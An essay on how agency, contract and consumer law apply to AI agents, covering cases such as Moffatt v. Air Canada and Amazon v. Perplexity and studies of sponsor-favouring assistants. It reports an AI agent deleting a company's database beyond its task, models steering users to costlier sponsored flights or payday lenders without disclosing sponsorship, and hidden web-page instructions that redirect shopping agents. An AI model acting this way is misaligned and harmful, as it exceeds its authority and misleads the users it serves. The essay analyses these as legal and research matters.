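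§ 2.02 would be easy to apply if a human contractor had done this. The job concerned a test environment, the token was for something else, and the deletion might have been permanent, so no reasonable contractor could have believed that PocketOS wanted it. The agent afterwards produced what Crane calls a confession, listing the safety rules it had violated. The confession is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of almost any record. But it suggests that written rules were in place and did not prevent the deletion.

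Railway could not see the agent's task. It received a request with a valid token, which appeared to come from PocketOS, so the agent's lack of authority would not necessarily give PocketOS a claim against Railway. Crane blames failures at both Cursor and Railway. The criticism of Railway is persuasive, since managing domains does not require permission to delete a database, and a token with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion however badly the model read its instructions. But PocketOS had also left the token where the agent could find it.

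### Contracts that software makes

American legislators have long allowed software to conclude contracts. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 (UETA), which defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can act without a person reviewing what it does. Under § 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no one knew what they were doing or read the terms. A person can also form a contract with a program, for instance by pressing a button that the person has reason to know will complete a purchase. The official commentary calls an electronic agent a tool, and despite its name it is not a legal agent. The drafters assumed that programs would stay within their preset programming, but they also foresaw software that acts autonomously and left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly.

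The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly prevents anyone from denying a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN does not define when an action is attributable, and UETA adds little, since § 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was "the act of the person". The two statutes therefore defeat the objection that no human agreed to the deal, but courts must still decide whose act it was and whether anything excuses it.

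Section 10 of UETA lets someone who types 100 instead of 10 into a shop's website cancel the order if the shop's software offered no chance to prevent or correct the error. The buyer must report the mistake promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and not have benefited from them. A shop cannot remove this right in its terms. The right may not help the user of an AI agent much, because it covers an error "made by the individual" in dealing with someone else's program, and here the individual's own program made the error. A lawyer could reply that if the AI agent is only a tool, its error is the user's error, just as it would be if a key had stuck. But many shops show a confirmation page before payment, and a court could regard that page as a chance to correct the error even if only the AI agent read it. Where § 10 gives no right to cancel, the parties' contract and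 the ordinary law of mistake apply.

The UN Commission on International Trade Law went further in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which has no force until a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party cannot rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. So the supplier in the earlier example could not enforce an order for 40,000 rubber ducks that was obviously a mistake. This gives users one of the main advantages of agency law without requiring a court to treat software as an agent.

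It is hard to say what the other party "knew" if it was also using software. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and in April 2017 a technical failure left it with almost no current offers to trade. B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed its software to use a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one unit of the currency ether in such a situation. Quoine's system automatically closed out some other customers' positions, and B2C2's software sold them ether at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. When B2C2 sued, Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew about.

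The majority reasoned that because B2C2's software only followed fixed rules, the knowledge that mattered was its programmer's, from the writing of the program up to the moment of the trade. It asked whether the programmer had known that only a mistaken party would ever accept such a price, and had meant to exploit the mistake. It found that he had not, so the contracts stood. Jonathan Mance dissented. He argued that a court should ask what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of these trades, and that such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

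Mance's test suits AI agents better. B2C2's programmer chose the number 10, but nobody specifies in advance what an agent built on a language model will offer. Its developer trained a general-purpose model and its user typed in a goal, and neither may have thought about the price. A court that looked for a human who knew of the mistake would usually find none, so the party that gained from an absurd bargain would usually keep it. The trial judge, who also ruled for B2C2 on the contract claim, had accepted that different considerations might apply to a computer that in effect had a mind of its own. UNCITRAL's phrase "should have known" would allow Mance's approach.

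### A $500 limit and a $900 purchase

Suppose a user tells an AI agent to buy a camera for no more than $500. The agent buys one for $900, its ordinary price, using the user's account and saved card at an online shop. The seller sees a normal order and cannot see the limit.

| Theory | Does the contract bind the user? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Yes, because the order is the user's own act | The seller had reason to know that something was wrong |
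| Actual authority | No, because the user forbade any price above $500 | Earlier messages showed that $500 was only a rough target |
| Apparent authority | Only if the user gave the seller reason to trust the agent with such a purchase | The user had paid for similar purchases by the agent without complaint |
| Mistake | Yes, because the seller neither knew of the mistake nor caused it | The price was absurd, or the seller had misled the agent |

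Even if an agent lacks actual authority, apparent authority may still bind the user, as it bound Paul to the $40 sale. Apparent authority must come from the user's own words or conduct. An agent's statement "I am authorised to spend $1,000" therefore does not create it, but the user's decision to give the agent access to an account with a saved card might. However, a seller who thinks the user is placing the order in person has no belief about an agent's authority. Mik raises the same problem in doubting whether customers see a shopping bot as separate from the shop. The tool theory avoids this problem because it does not depend on what the seller believes about an agent.

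American law lets one side out of a contract for its own mistake only in limited circumstances, mainly when enforcement would be unconscionable or when the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. None of these applies to a camera bought at its ordinary price. If the agent had agreed to pay $9,000 for the same camera, the user would have a much better case. In any event, a user who keeps the camera after learning what happened has accepted the purchase, which agency lawyers call ratification.

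It seems right for the user to normally pay the $900. Only the user knew about the limit, and the user could have enforced it by giving the agent a card that declines any charge above $500. The seller could have learned of the limit only by questioning every customer. This reasoning would be weaker if sellers could check an agent's spending limit automatically.

### When a business's software misinforms a customer

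In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the business wanted to disown its software. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt read in a reply from the chatbot on Air Canada's website that travellers could claim the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after their ticket was issued. He bought full-price tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then applied for a refund of the difference. Air Canada refused. Another page on its website, which the chatbot had linked to, ruled out claims after travel.

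Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and the customer, Moffatt, had no reason to think one part of the website more reliable than another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

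The airline's argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a human employee, since a business is generally liable for what its staff tell customers in the course of their work. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it rests on the airline's carelessness, so a business that tested its system thoroughly might avoid liability on this ground for the occasional wrong answer. If a court instead treated the software's answer as the company's own offer, which the customer accepted by paying, how careful the company had been would make no difference.

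### Can a user let an AI agent into a shop that bans it?

A user may be happy for an AI agent to use their account on a website while the company that runs the site is not. The assistant in Comet, a browser made by the AI search company Perplexity, can shop through a user's Amazon account. Amazon objected in its *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), sent on 31 October, that the assistant entered its store covertly. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, which prohibits access to a computer without authorisation, and on a similar Californian statute. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that Amazon sued in November 2025.

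In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco, Maxine Chesney, ordered Perplexity to keep out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems while the case continued. According to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*, there was strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On this view, Perplexity needed permission from both the user and Amazon. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, suspended the order later that month and set it aside on 4 August.

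According to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the appeal judges asked who had accessed Amazon's computers; they did not hold that a user's permission overrides Amazon's refusal. They reasoned that the assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it could not access anything in the legal sense. The user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, through the user's own computer. That distinguished the case from *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the same court found against a company that kept entering Facebook accounts with the account holders' consent after Facebook had told it to stop. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), no court had decided the question before.

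The decision fits the Restatement's view of programs as instruments of the people who use them. It covers only access under the hacking statutes, and the judges expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, such as tort. It also leaves users exposed to liability, because a footnote preserves Amazon's right to control access through its terms of service, which bind the customers who accept them. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's post, worries that people could incur serious liability just for not checking the terms of every website they visit. He also acknowledges that Amazon had made its wishes clear and that websites need some power to keep out hostile software. It is also unclear how much a provider like Perplexity can help its users before a court treats the provider as the one gaining access.

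FindLaw (2026) reports that Amazon asked the full appeals court on 18 August to rehear the case. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, which now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. A day earlier, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, with a message that unauthorised AI agents violate the Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed". Meta had refused a request to remove Amazon from Muse.

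The case is therefore back before the trial court, with the contract question undecided. For now, the user's permission protects the developer against a charge of hacking, at least on facts like these, but it does not give the AI agent a right to enter. Similarly, if a gym member lends a friend their membership card, the gym may still turn the friend away.

### Disclosures that only software reads

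Consumer law usually protects buyers by requiring sellers to disclose information. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises an article in the *German Law Journal* by Christoph Busch of the University of Osnabrück, who argues that this method fails when an AI agent does the buying. The method depends on a person reading and weighing the information. Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, for example, an online seller must state the total price just before the customer orders and label the order button with words such as "order with obligation to pay". If the label is missing, the contract does not bind the consumer. But if an AI agent clicks a correctly labelled button while its user is asleep, the seller has complied with the law even though no person saw the warning.

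A law requiring a human to see the final page would undo much of the delegation. Busch instead wants consumer law that works for both people and machines. Disclosure may even become more useful, since an AI agent can read forty pages of terms that hardly any shopper would open. But AI agents can also be easier to mislead. Busch warns that a web page may contain hidden instructions that cause an AI agent to buy something its user didn't want. If the seller planted them, the law of mistake should release the user, because the seller caused the error. If a stranger hid them in a product review, the seller is as innocent as the one who sold the $900 camera, and the tool theory would make the user pay. As a partial remedy, EU consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, although this does not cover a hotel room booked for a particular date.

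## Whose interests must an AI agent serve?

An AI agent can follow its user's instructions and still put someone else's interests first. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and $450, but buys it for $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The user never learns of the lower offer. *AI Agents and the Law*, which gives this example, points out that a human agent who did the same would breach the duty of loyalty.

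### What loyalty forbids

Section 8.01 of the Restatement sets out the general duty, and the next four sections turn it into specific prohibitions, which the principal can waive by informed consent. A human travel agent could breach all four in a week of ordinary bookings:

| Section | What a legal agent may not do | How a travel agent might do it |
|---|---|---|
| § 8.02 | Take a material benefit from a transaction made for the principal | Accept $60 from a hotel for sending a client there |
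| § 8.03 | Support the other side in a transaction | Tell the hotel, while bargaining over the rate, that the client would pay up to $300 |
| § 8.04 | Compete with the principal or help a competitor | Help a rival exhibitor take the rooms that the client wanted for a trade fair |
| § 8.05 | Use the principal's property or confidential information for other purposes | Sell the client's travel dates to an advertiser |

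Without a duty of loyalty, the traveller would have to forbid each of these things in advance, along with everything else an agent might think of, and the agent could then look for gaps in the list. According to the Restatement's commentary, which Kolt quotes, loyalty makes such explicit prohibitions unnecessary. It also limits how an agent may interpret its instructions, since the agent may not use an ambiguity to benefit itself or a third party without the principal's consent. Kolt adds that the duty reveals conflicts of interest before they do harm, which matters because the principal often doesn't know that a conflict exists.

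### Disloyalty without self-interest

For-profit companies build the most advanced AI agents, and an agent can earn its maker a commission even if it has no interests of its own. Legal scholars once thought that software could not have such conflicts of interest. Margaret Radin wrote in 2000 that people trust computers more than humans because computers "do not embezzle". Kolt accepts that evidence of AI agents pursuing their own interests is still limited, though growing.

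A company usually steers a model through the *system prompt*, a set of instructions that accompanies the user's request and that the user normally doesn't see. Models generally give these instructions priority over the user's. In February 2025, OpenAI's published rules for its models ranked the platform's instructions first, developers' second and users' third. Such a ranking is useful because without it any user could switch off a safety rule. It also suits a shop's own assistant, which customers don't expect to recommend a competitor. The ranking becomes a problem when a company offers the assistant as the buyer's helper but tells it which sellers to prefer.

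An AI agent's conflict of interest need not be financial. In another example from *AI Agents and the Law*, an agent buys the more expensive of two identical phonographs because its seller has promised to help end animal cruelty, a cause that fits the values the developer trained into the agent. The user may share those values, but was never asked whether to pay more for them.

### Shadow principals

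Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, calls developers the "shadow principals" of AI agents, meaning that they have a persistent, extensive and hidden, though incomplete, influence over software that is supposedly acting for the user. A few months earlier, Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, used the same phrase for a wider group that includes platforms and advertisers.

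According to The Regulatory Review, Lee finds that developers fall outside the existing categories of agency law, so courts have no clear basis for imposing certain duties on them that would protect users and third parties. A developer is not obviously the user's agent, because it has not agreed to act under the user's control. The Restatement allows coprincipals to appoint one agent for the same transaction, as a couple might appoint an estate agent, but a user who asks an assistant to find a hotel has not agreed to share it with anyone. The developer is not an ordinary third party either because, unlike the hotel, it shapes the assistant that negotiates for the user.

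Lee would keep agency law and adapt its fiduciary duties, including loyalty, to take account of shadow principals. In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) doubt that courts will make this change through the common law, because an agency relationship requires the principal to have direct control. They want legislation that imposes the duty of loyalty on developers and deployers, since software cannot owe duties, as DeMott also holds. Including deployers seems right, because if only the developer owed loyalty, a travel site could take a neutral model and add its own list of favoured hotels.

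### What computer science left out

*AI Agents and the Law*, by Mark Riedl and Deven Desai, finds that computer scientists have dealt well with one of agency law's concerns, the incompleteness of instructions, but have neglected others. Both fields have worked out ways to fill the gaps in instructions. But AI companies mostly train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and Riedl and Desai argue that a model can meet all three standards and still be disloyal. An assistant that buys the $450 item has been helpful, because it did the task within the limit, and has caused no apparent harm.

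Computer scientists have also mostly considered two parties, the software and the person who sets its goal, whereas agency law includes a third, the person the agent deals with. A seller who deals with an agent needs to know whether there is a principal and who it is, to judge whether the principal can pay. If a human agent conceals the principal, the seller can hold the agent personally to the contract. That rule gives human agents a reason to be open, but it has no effect on software. Riedl and Desai think that online shops already solve much of this problem by demanding payment details. The problem remains in dealings that happen before payment or without it. For example, a bot may reserve restaurant tables for resale and leave the restaurant with empty seats and nobody to charge.

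They therefore propose that developers train AI agents to be loyal to the user, except where this would break the law, and to disclose whom they represent. This could work well against accidental disloyalty. It is a weaker remedy for disloyalty caused by the commission, because the company that would have to train the agent also earns that commission.

### Do AI agents favour sponsors?

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 language models as booking assistants for a company that earned commission from some airlines. The model could recommend either a sponsored flight or a comparable one at roughly half the price. The system prompt suggested favouring the sponsors but did not require it. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user, picking the sponsors at random for each trial. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended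 the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

Users who seemed well off got the sponsored recommendation 64% of the time, against 49% for those who seemed poor. To see what drove the choice, Wu and colleagues also varied the user's wealth and the commission rate, and fitted this model to the results:

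log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (c₀ − c₁)/w + γ × r × c₁

Here c₁ is the price of the sponsored flight, c₀ the price of the other, w the user's wealth and r the commission rate. α measures the model's baseline tendency to favour the sponsor, β the weight it gives to the user's money and γ the weight it gives to the company's. If the sponsored flight costs $1,300 and the other $600, the fraction that β multiplies is −1.75 for a user with $400 and almost zero for one with $200,000. Most of the language models had a high α and responded to the user's wealth, but less consistently to the size of the commission. This is some evidence that they were following a hint rather than optimising for the company's profit.

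In another test, the user had already chosen an airline that was not a sponsor. When a model brought up the sponsored flight anyway, it failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about the flights, so a ban on lying would not address this problem, but a duty of disclosure would.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the work with two older OpenAI models and ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time and the OpenAI models 53.0%. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table first, the rates fell to 1.0% and zero. This remedy is easy and effective, but the user has to know to ask for it, and a loyal agent is supposed to make such instructions unnecessary. A table of prices would also do little for someone who should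 not buy the product at all. When the system prompt instructed the two OpenAI models to promote payday lenders, they promoted them to a user in financial distress in all 200 trials.

The exact percentages deserve some caution. Maier and colleagues at first measured a rate of only 4.7%, because the model that classified the answers had too little output space to finish its classifications. Newer models have since replaced many of those tested in both studies. Because the system prompt asked the models to favour sponsors, neither study shows that they would do so without that instruction.

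Shopping agents seem to discount labelled advertisements, but a platform can still steer them with its own endorsements. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested shopping agents on product listings and found that a "Sponsored" tag made an agent less likely to choose an item, while an "Overall Pick" tag made it much more likely to do so.

An assistant that only advises must also persuade a person. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose books through a search page or a chatbot, unaware that the researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored". *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises the two experiments, which had 2,012 participants. A chatbot that actively promoted the sponsored books got substantially more people to choose them than ordinary search placement did. But when the researchers offered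 to swap the book for a dollar, they found no significant difference in how many people kept the book. So the chatbot changed what people chose, but by this rather crude measure it did not clearly leave them with books they valued less.

### Favouring the developer, or the first offer

A company can also benefit from its own agent's choices when no sponsor is involved. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* describes an experiment in which two coding agents added AI features to programs and could pick any company's software kit. Anthropic's Claude Code chose Anthropic's kit more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex nearly always chose OpenAI's. When the researchers described the rival's kit as faster and better documented, Codex mostly switched, but Claude Code still chose Anthropic's 88% of the time.

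The same Claude model without Claude Code's scaffolding chose Anthropic's kit only 22% of the time, or 16% after the rival's kit got the better description. The scaffolding included a note on when to use a tool for Anthropic's kit, which the model apparently took as a reason to prefer it. Such favouritism can arise without anyone ordering it, so a rule that covered only paid or deliberate steering might miss it. Users may not lose much, since many would expect a company's coding tool to favour its own products. Neither agent rated code higher when it believed its own company's model had written it.

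Some biases benefit no one in particular. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market in which customers' AI agents dealt with AI agents for restaurants and building contractors. Each customer's agent had to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price. All the models showed a severe bias towards the first proposal they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a good offer. Showing the agents 100 search results instead of three reduced the total benefit to customers by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

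A lawyer would call this a lack of care rather than a lack of loyalty, because the software isn't serving anyone else. But the user loses money either way and may not be able to tell the difference. A seller who knows about the bias can exploit it just by answering first.

### Rules against hidden conflicts

Kolt discusses several ways to translate loyalty into rules for AI agents, including a duty to disclose facts that might create a conflict of interest. The booking assistant would have to reveal that the airline pays commission, which most of the models in Wu and colleagues' test often failed to do. Genasci Smith and colleagues support disclosure but don't think it is enough. It helps only people who have the time and skill to assess it and can go elsewhere if they dislike the terms. The user of an AI agent may never see the options it rejected.

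A duty of confidentiality would stop the assistant from telling the hotel what the traveller can afford. Genasci Smith and colleagues would extend the duty so that companies could use what an agent learns only to carry out the user's instructions. Any other use, including advertising and training new models, would require the user's informed consent. The duty would not stop an assistant from recommending the more expensive flight, because doing so requires no confidential information.

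The most demanding rule is a rebuttable presumption of disloyalty, which Kolt adapts from a proposal by the privacy scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog. The law would assume that the agent had acted against the user's interests unless someone explained how its actions served them. For the $1,300 flight, the explanation might be that the traveller wanted a shorter journey or a refundable ticket, and someone would have to show this. This puts the burden on the side that has the information. The explanation should rest on records of the options found, the system prompt and any commission, rather than on the model's stated reasons. Applying the rule to every small purchase, such as a box of packing tape, would be expensive, so it makes most sense for large purchases or where the company has a known conflict of interest.

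All three rules face an objection that Lina Khan and David Pozen raised in 2019, in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. They were answering Jack Balkin's proposal to make online platforms fiduciaries of the people whose data they hold. A company's directors already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders, and a platform funded by targeted advertising profits from the conduct that loyalty to users would restrain. Khan and Pozen doubted that a firm with such divided loyalties could truly be a fiduciary. An AI shopping assistant that earns commission from sellers creates much the same conflict.

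Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that companies in healthcare and finance already owe duties to patients and clients, which coexist with duties to shareholders and sometimes override them. This is a good answer to the objection about shareholders, since directors must obey the law even when breaking it would be profitable, and a statute could therefore put the user first. It doesn't resolve the objection about business models. A company that charges users a subscription can be loyal to them and still make money, but one that sells its recommendations would have to stop doing so or persuade a court to accept a weaker version of loyalty. Khan and Pozen's argument is therefore a reason to ban specific practices, such as undisclosed commissions, instead of relying on a general promise to be loyal. Genasci Smith and colleagues do include a ban on steering users towards a company's own products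 or partners in ways that materially harm those users, and the draft AI AGENT Act in the US Senate has a similar provision.

*Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, an Open Markets Institute report by Sally Hubbard, would also accept a less ambitious solution, in which policymakers ensure either that AI agents work for users or that users understand when an agent works for a corporation. The second option avoids Khan and Pozen's problem, because an agent that openly works for a company, as a shop assistant does, deceives nobody. But it again relies on disclosure, and it does little for users who can't find an agent that works for them.

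Enforcement would be hard under any of these rules. Genasci Smith and colleagues observe that users cannot see the breach and usually lose too little to sue over it. Someone who overpaid by $25 will not hire a lawyer, even if a million others overpaid by the same amount.

### What limits loyalty to the user?

An AI agent that is perfectly loyal to its user could still do a great deal of harm. It might reserve tables at six restaurants so that its user can decide at the last minute, or flood a competitor's page with fake reviews. Kolt addresses this with a principle of inclusivity, under which AI agents should serve wider social interests as well as the user's. Kolt is surely right that loyalty to users alone is not enough, but leaves open whose interests should count, how much weight they should get and who should decide.

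The assistant that bought the more expensive phonograph was serving an interest beyond the user's, and Riedl and Desai treat it as disloyal. If developers may choose which social interests their agents serve, shadow principals can use inclusivity to justify overruling the user. An AI agent that weighed everyone's interests in every purchase would also represent no one well. The traveller wants a lower room rate and the hotel wants a higher one, and bargaining depends on each having its own representative.

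One way to avoid leaving the choice to developers is to use the limits already set in a society's laws. Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law and AI and several co-authors propose this in a *Fordham Law Review* article that The Regulatory Review summarises. They want developers to design AI agents for high-stakes settings as "Law-Following AIs", which would refuse to break the law even to advance the principal's goals. The law would impose duties directly on the software without necessarily making it a legal person. Developers would not have to translate each statute into code, because AI systems can already reason about laws written in ordinary language. Future agents could identify the applicable law, track changes to it and seek help with difficult cases.

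Agency law sets a similar limit, since a human agent has a duty to obey only lawful instructions. A law-following AI agent could even protect its user from the company behind it. Wu and colleagues suggest that concealing a sponsorship may breach American rules against deceptive advertising. If it does, a law-following assistant would have to disclose the sponsorship even if its system prompt prohibited this.

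One objection is that the law is often unclear. Gervais and Nay, who also want AI systems to understand the law, wrote in 2023 that this understanding would cover most everyday situations but never the edge cases that need a human court. An AI agent can sensibly ask for help when it is unsure, but that again means interrupting people. The agent could also be too strict. People tolerate much minor lawbreaking, and a delivery company would not want an agent to cancel a round because a van had to double-park for two minutes. Limiting the proposal to high-stakes settings reduces this problem.

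Bad laws are a more serious difficulty. In a country that bans criticism of the government, a law-following agent would refuse to help a dissident publish an article, and millions of such agents would enforce the ban more thoroughly than any police force could. Developers could tell agents to ignore unjust laws, but then they would again be choosing the values. Plenty of harmful conduct is also legal. If no law forbids reserving six tables, a law-following agent may reserve them all, so the proposal answers only part of Kolt's concern.

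A legal duty on the software could set a standard for its conduct, but any sanction would still have to fall on a person or company. A legislature could get much the same result by requiring developers to build agents that refuse illegal instructions and penalising developers who don't.

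## Can rewards and penalties steer an AI agent?

Most principals supplement a human agent's sense of duty with a bonus or a share of the profits, and the agent knows that misconduct can lead to dismissal, a lawsuit or a ruined reputation. Economists have calculated how large a bonus must be when the principal cannot see how hard the agent works. The same calculation shows which agents a bonus can influence.

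### How large a bonus has to be

Suppose a shop owner hires a manager to launch a new product. A successful launch is worth 100 to the owner and a failed one is worth nothing. The launch has an 80% chance of success if the manager works hard and a 40% chance otherwise. The manager would need 10 to make up for the time and trouble of working hard. The owner sees only the result, so any bonus has to depend on success. The manager is risk-neutral, meaning only average earnings matter, and has no savings to pay a fine with.

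If the bonus for success is b, hard work pays the manager at least as well as coasting when

0.8b − 10 ≥ 0.4b

The smallest bonus that meets this condition is 25.

| Arrangement | Does the manager work hard? | Owner's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | No | 0.4 × 100 = 40 |
| Bonus of 25 for success | Yes | 0.8 × (100 − 25) = 60 |
| Owner can see effort and pays 10 for it | Yes | 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 |

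The bonus is worth paying, but the owner still gets 10 less than if the manager's effort were visible. That 10 goes to the manager, who earns 20 on average for work that costs 10. If the manager had savings, the owner could instead offer 15 for success and charge a fine of 10 for failure. Success would still leave the manager 25 better off than failure, so the manager would still have a reason to work hard, but the manager's average earnings would fall to 10 and the owner would keep 70. Agents are easier to motivate when they have something to lose, which an AI agent does not.

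Suppose the owner replaces the manager with an AI agent whose choices do not depend on money. The agent succeeds with the same probability p whatever the bonus b, so the owner's expected gain is p × (100 − b), which is highest when b is zero. If p is 0.4, a bonus of 25 reduces the expected gain from 40 to 30, and a bonus of 90 reduces it to 4.

A bonus can still work if it goes to a company. A vendor that can raise the agent's success rate from 0.4 to 0.8 by spending 10 on testing is in the same position as the manager, and a bonus of 25 will persuade it to test. Losses can also persuade a company to test. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* mentions a founder whose AI tools quoted customers the wrong prices. He honoured the quotes and kept testing the software to prevent more errors.

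### Why software may not want money

Kolt doubts that bonuses can motivate AI agents themselves, and quotes Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote in *Remedies for Robots* (2019) that "robots don't necessarily care about money". Robots maximise whatever their programmers have told them to maximise. Shares motivate a chief executive only because the executive already wants to be rich.

A developer could try to give an AI agent this desire. The philosopher Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt also quotes, objects that a program that cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else. The developer would have created the problem that agency law tries to solve. For example, an AI agent that kept 5% of a shop's revenue, and wanted the money, would have a reason to sell stock below cost, because its income would rise with revenue while the owner bore the losses.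 People who hire a human manager accept this risk because the manager is already self-interested, and a well-designed bonus puts some of that self-interest to use. With software, the principal would have to create the self-interest and then spend money to control it.

This is a good argument against giving software its own money. But software without money can still act against its owner's interests, as the boat-racing system did, and the owner cannot solve this problem with a bonus.

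### Do tips and threats improve the work?

Users have still tried promising bonuses to AI models. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin has said that models tend to do better under threat, and a social media post in late 2023 suggested that they give better answers for a tip. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested tipping soon afterward by adding offers of $1 to $1,000 "for a perfect response" to prompts for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. It also tested the sentence "I won't tip by the way."

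Larger experiments have since found little effect. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 198 PhD-level science questions and 100 engineering questions, asking each question 25 times with each version of the prompt. They offered tips of a thousand and a trillion dollars, and threatened to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy. None of this made a meaningful difference overall. One prompt, about a mother who needed money for cancer treatment, raised one model's score on the engineering questions by nearly 10 percentage points. A shutdown threat written as an email lowered two models' scores, apparently because they responded to the email instead of answering the question.

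Results on single questions did rise by as much as 36 points or fall by as much as 35, but Meincke and colleagues found no way to predict which prompt would help with which question. Some of these swings may be due to chance, since 25 attempts is a small sample and there were thousands of comparisons.

*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on eight tasks that economists designed to measure human effort, such as counting the zeros in a table or decoding a string of letters. Average accuracy was 68.6% when the prompt offered $0.50 for each correct answer and 68.1% when it ruled out any payment, a difference that was not statistically significant. Telling the models to act as human participants made no difference either. Belotti and colleagues suggest that researchers could use this lack of response to payment to catch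 people who secretly have a chatbot do paid online experiments for them.

Their explanation, that a language model has no effort to adjust because each query sets off a fixed computation, seems too strong. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found that models can do better work when asked to, but that rewards do not have this effect. They first asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and used the answers to rank each model's preferences. The rankings correctly predicted 94% of the choices that had not been used to build them. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, whose sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Three other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome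 had been promised for each.

| What the researchers compared | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| A plea to do excellent work, against no plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, and so on), against "a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause as the prize, against no prize | 40.5% |

The first result is no better than chance, while the plea worked in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Some of the improvement may reflect the judges' preference for longer entries, since the plea also produced more words, but translations improved too, and they leave less room for padding. A user who wants better work therefore has good reason to simply ask for it.

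Promises of money do have some effect. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, gave five older models a choice of two tasks and found that a promise of $1,000, or a threat of punishment, made them much more likely to pick the task it came with. Neither reliably improved the work once they had started, but telling a model that there was no point in trying hard made its answers shorter and worse. The finding about choice is a little worrying for agents that shop, because a supplier could make promises as easily as a user could. But picking one of two laboratory exercises is very different from picking a supplier, which these experiments did not test.

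None of the models in these studies had a bank account or any prospect of spending the money they were offered, and a person who knew that an offer was fictional might ignore it too. The experiments show that promising an AI agent a bonus is a poor way to get better work, but not how software would behave if it owned property and had learned to value it, which is the case that worries Oliver.

### Training reward as a kind of pay

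Models do respond to one kind of reward, but only while a developer is training them. Desai and Riedl describe the usual method. People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains a second system to predict their ratings. The developer then uses the predicted ratings as numerical rewards and adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. Another language model can rate the answers instead of people.

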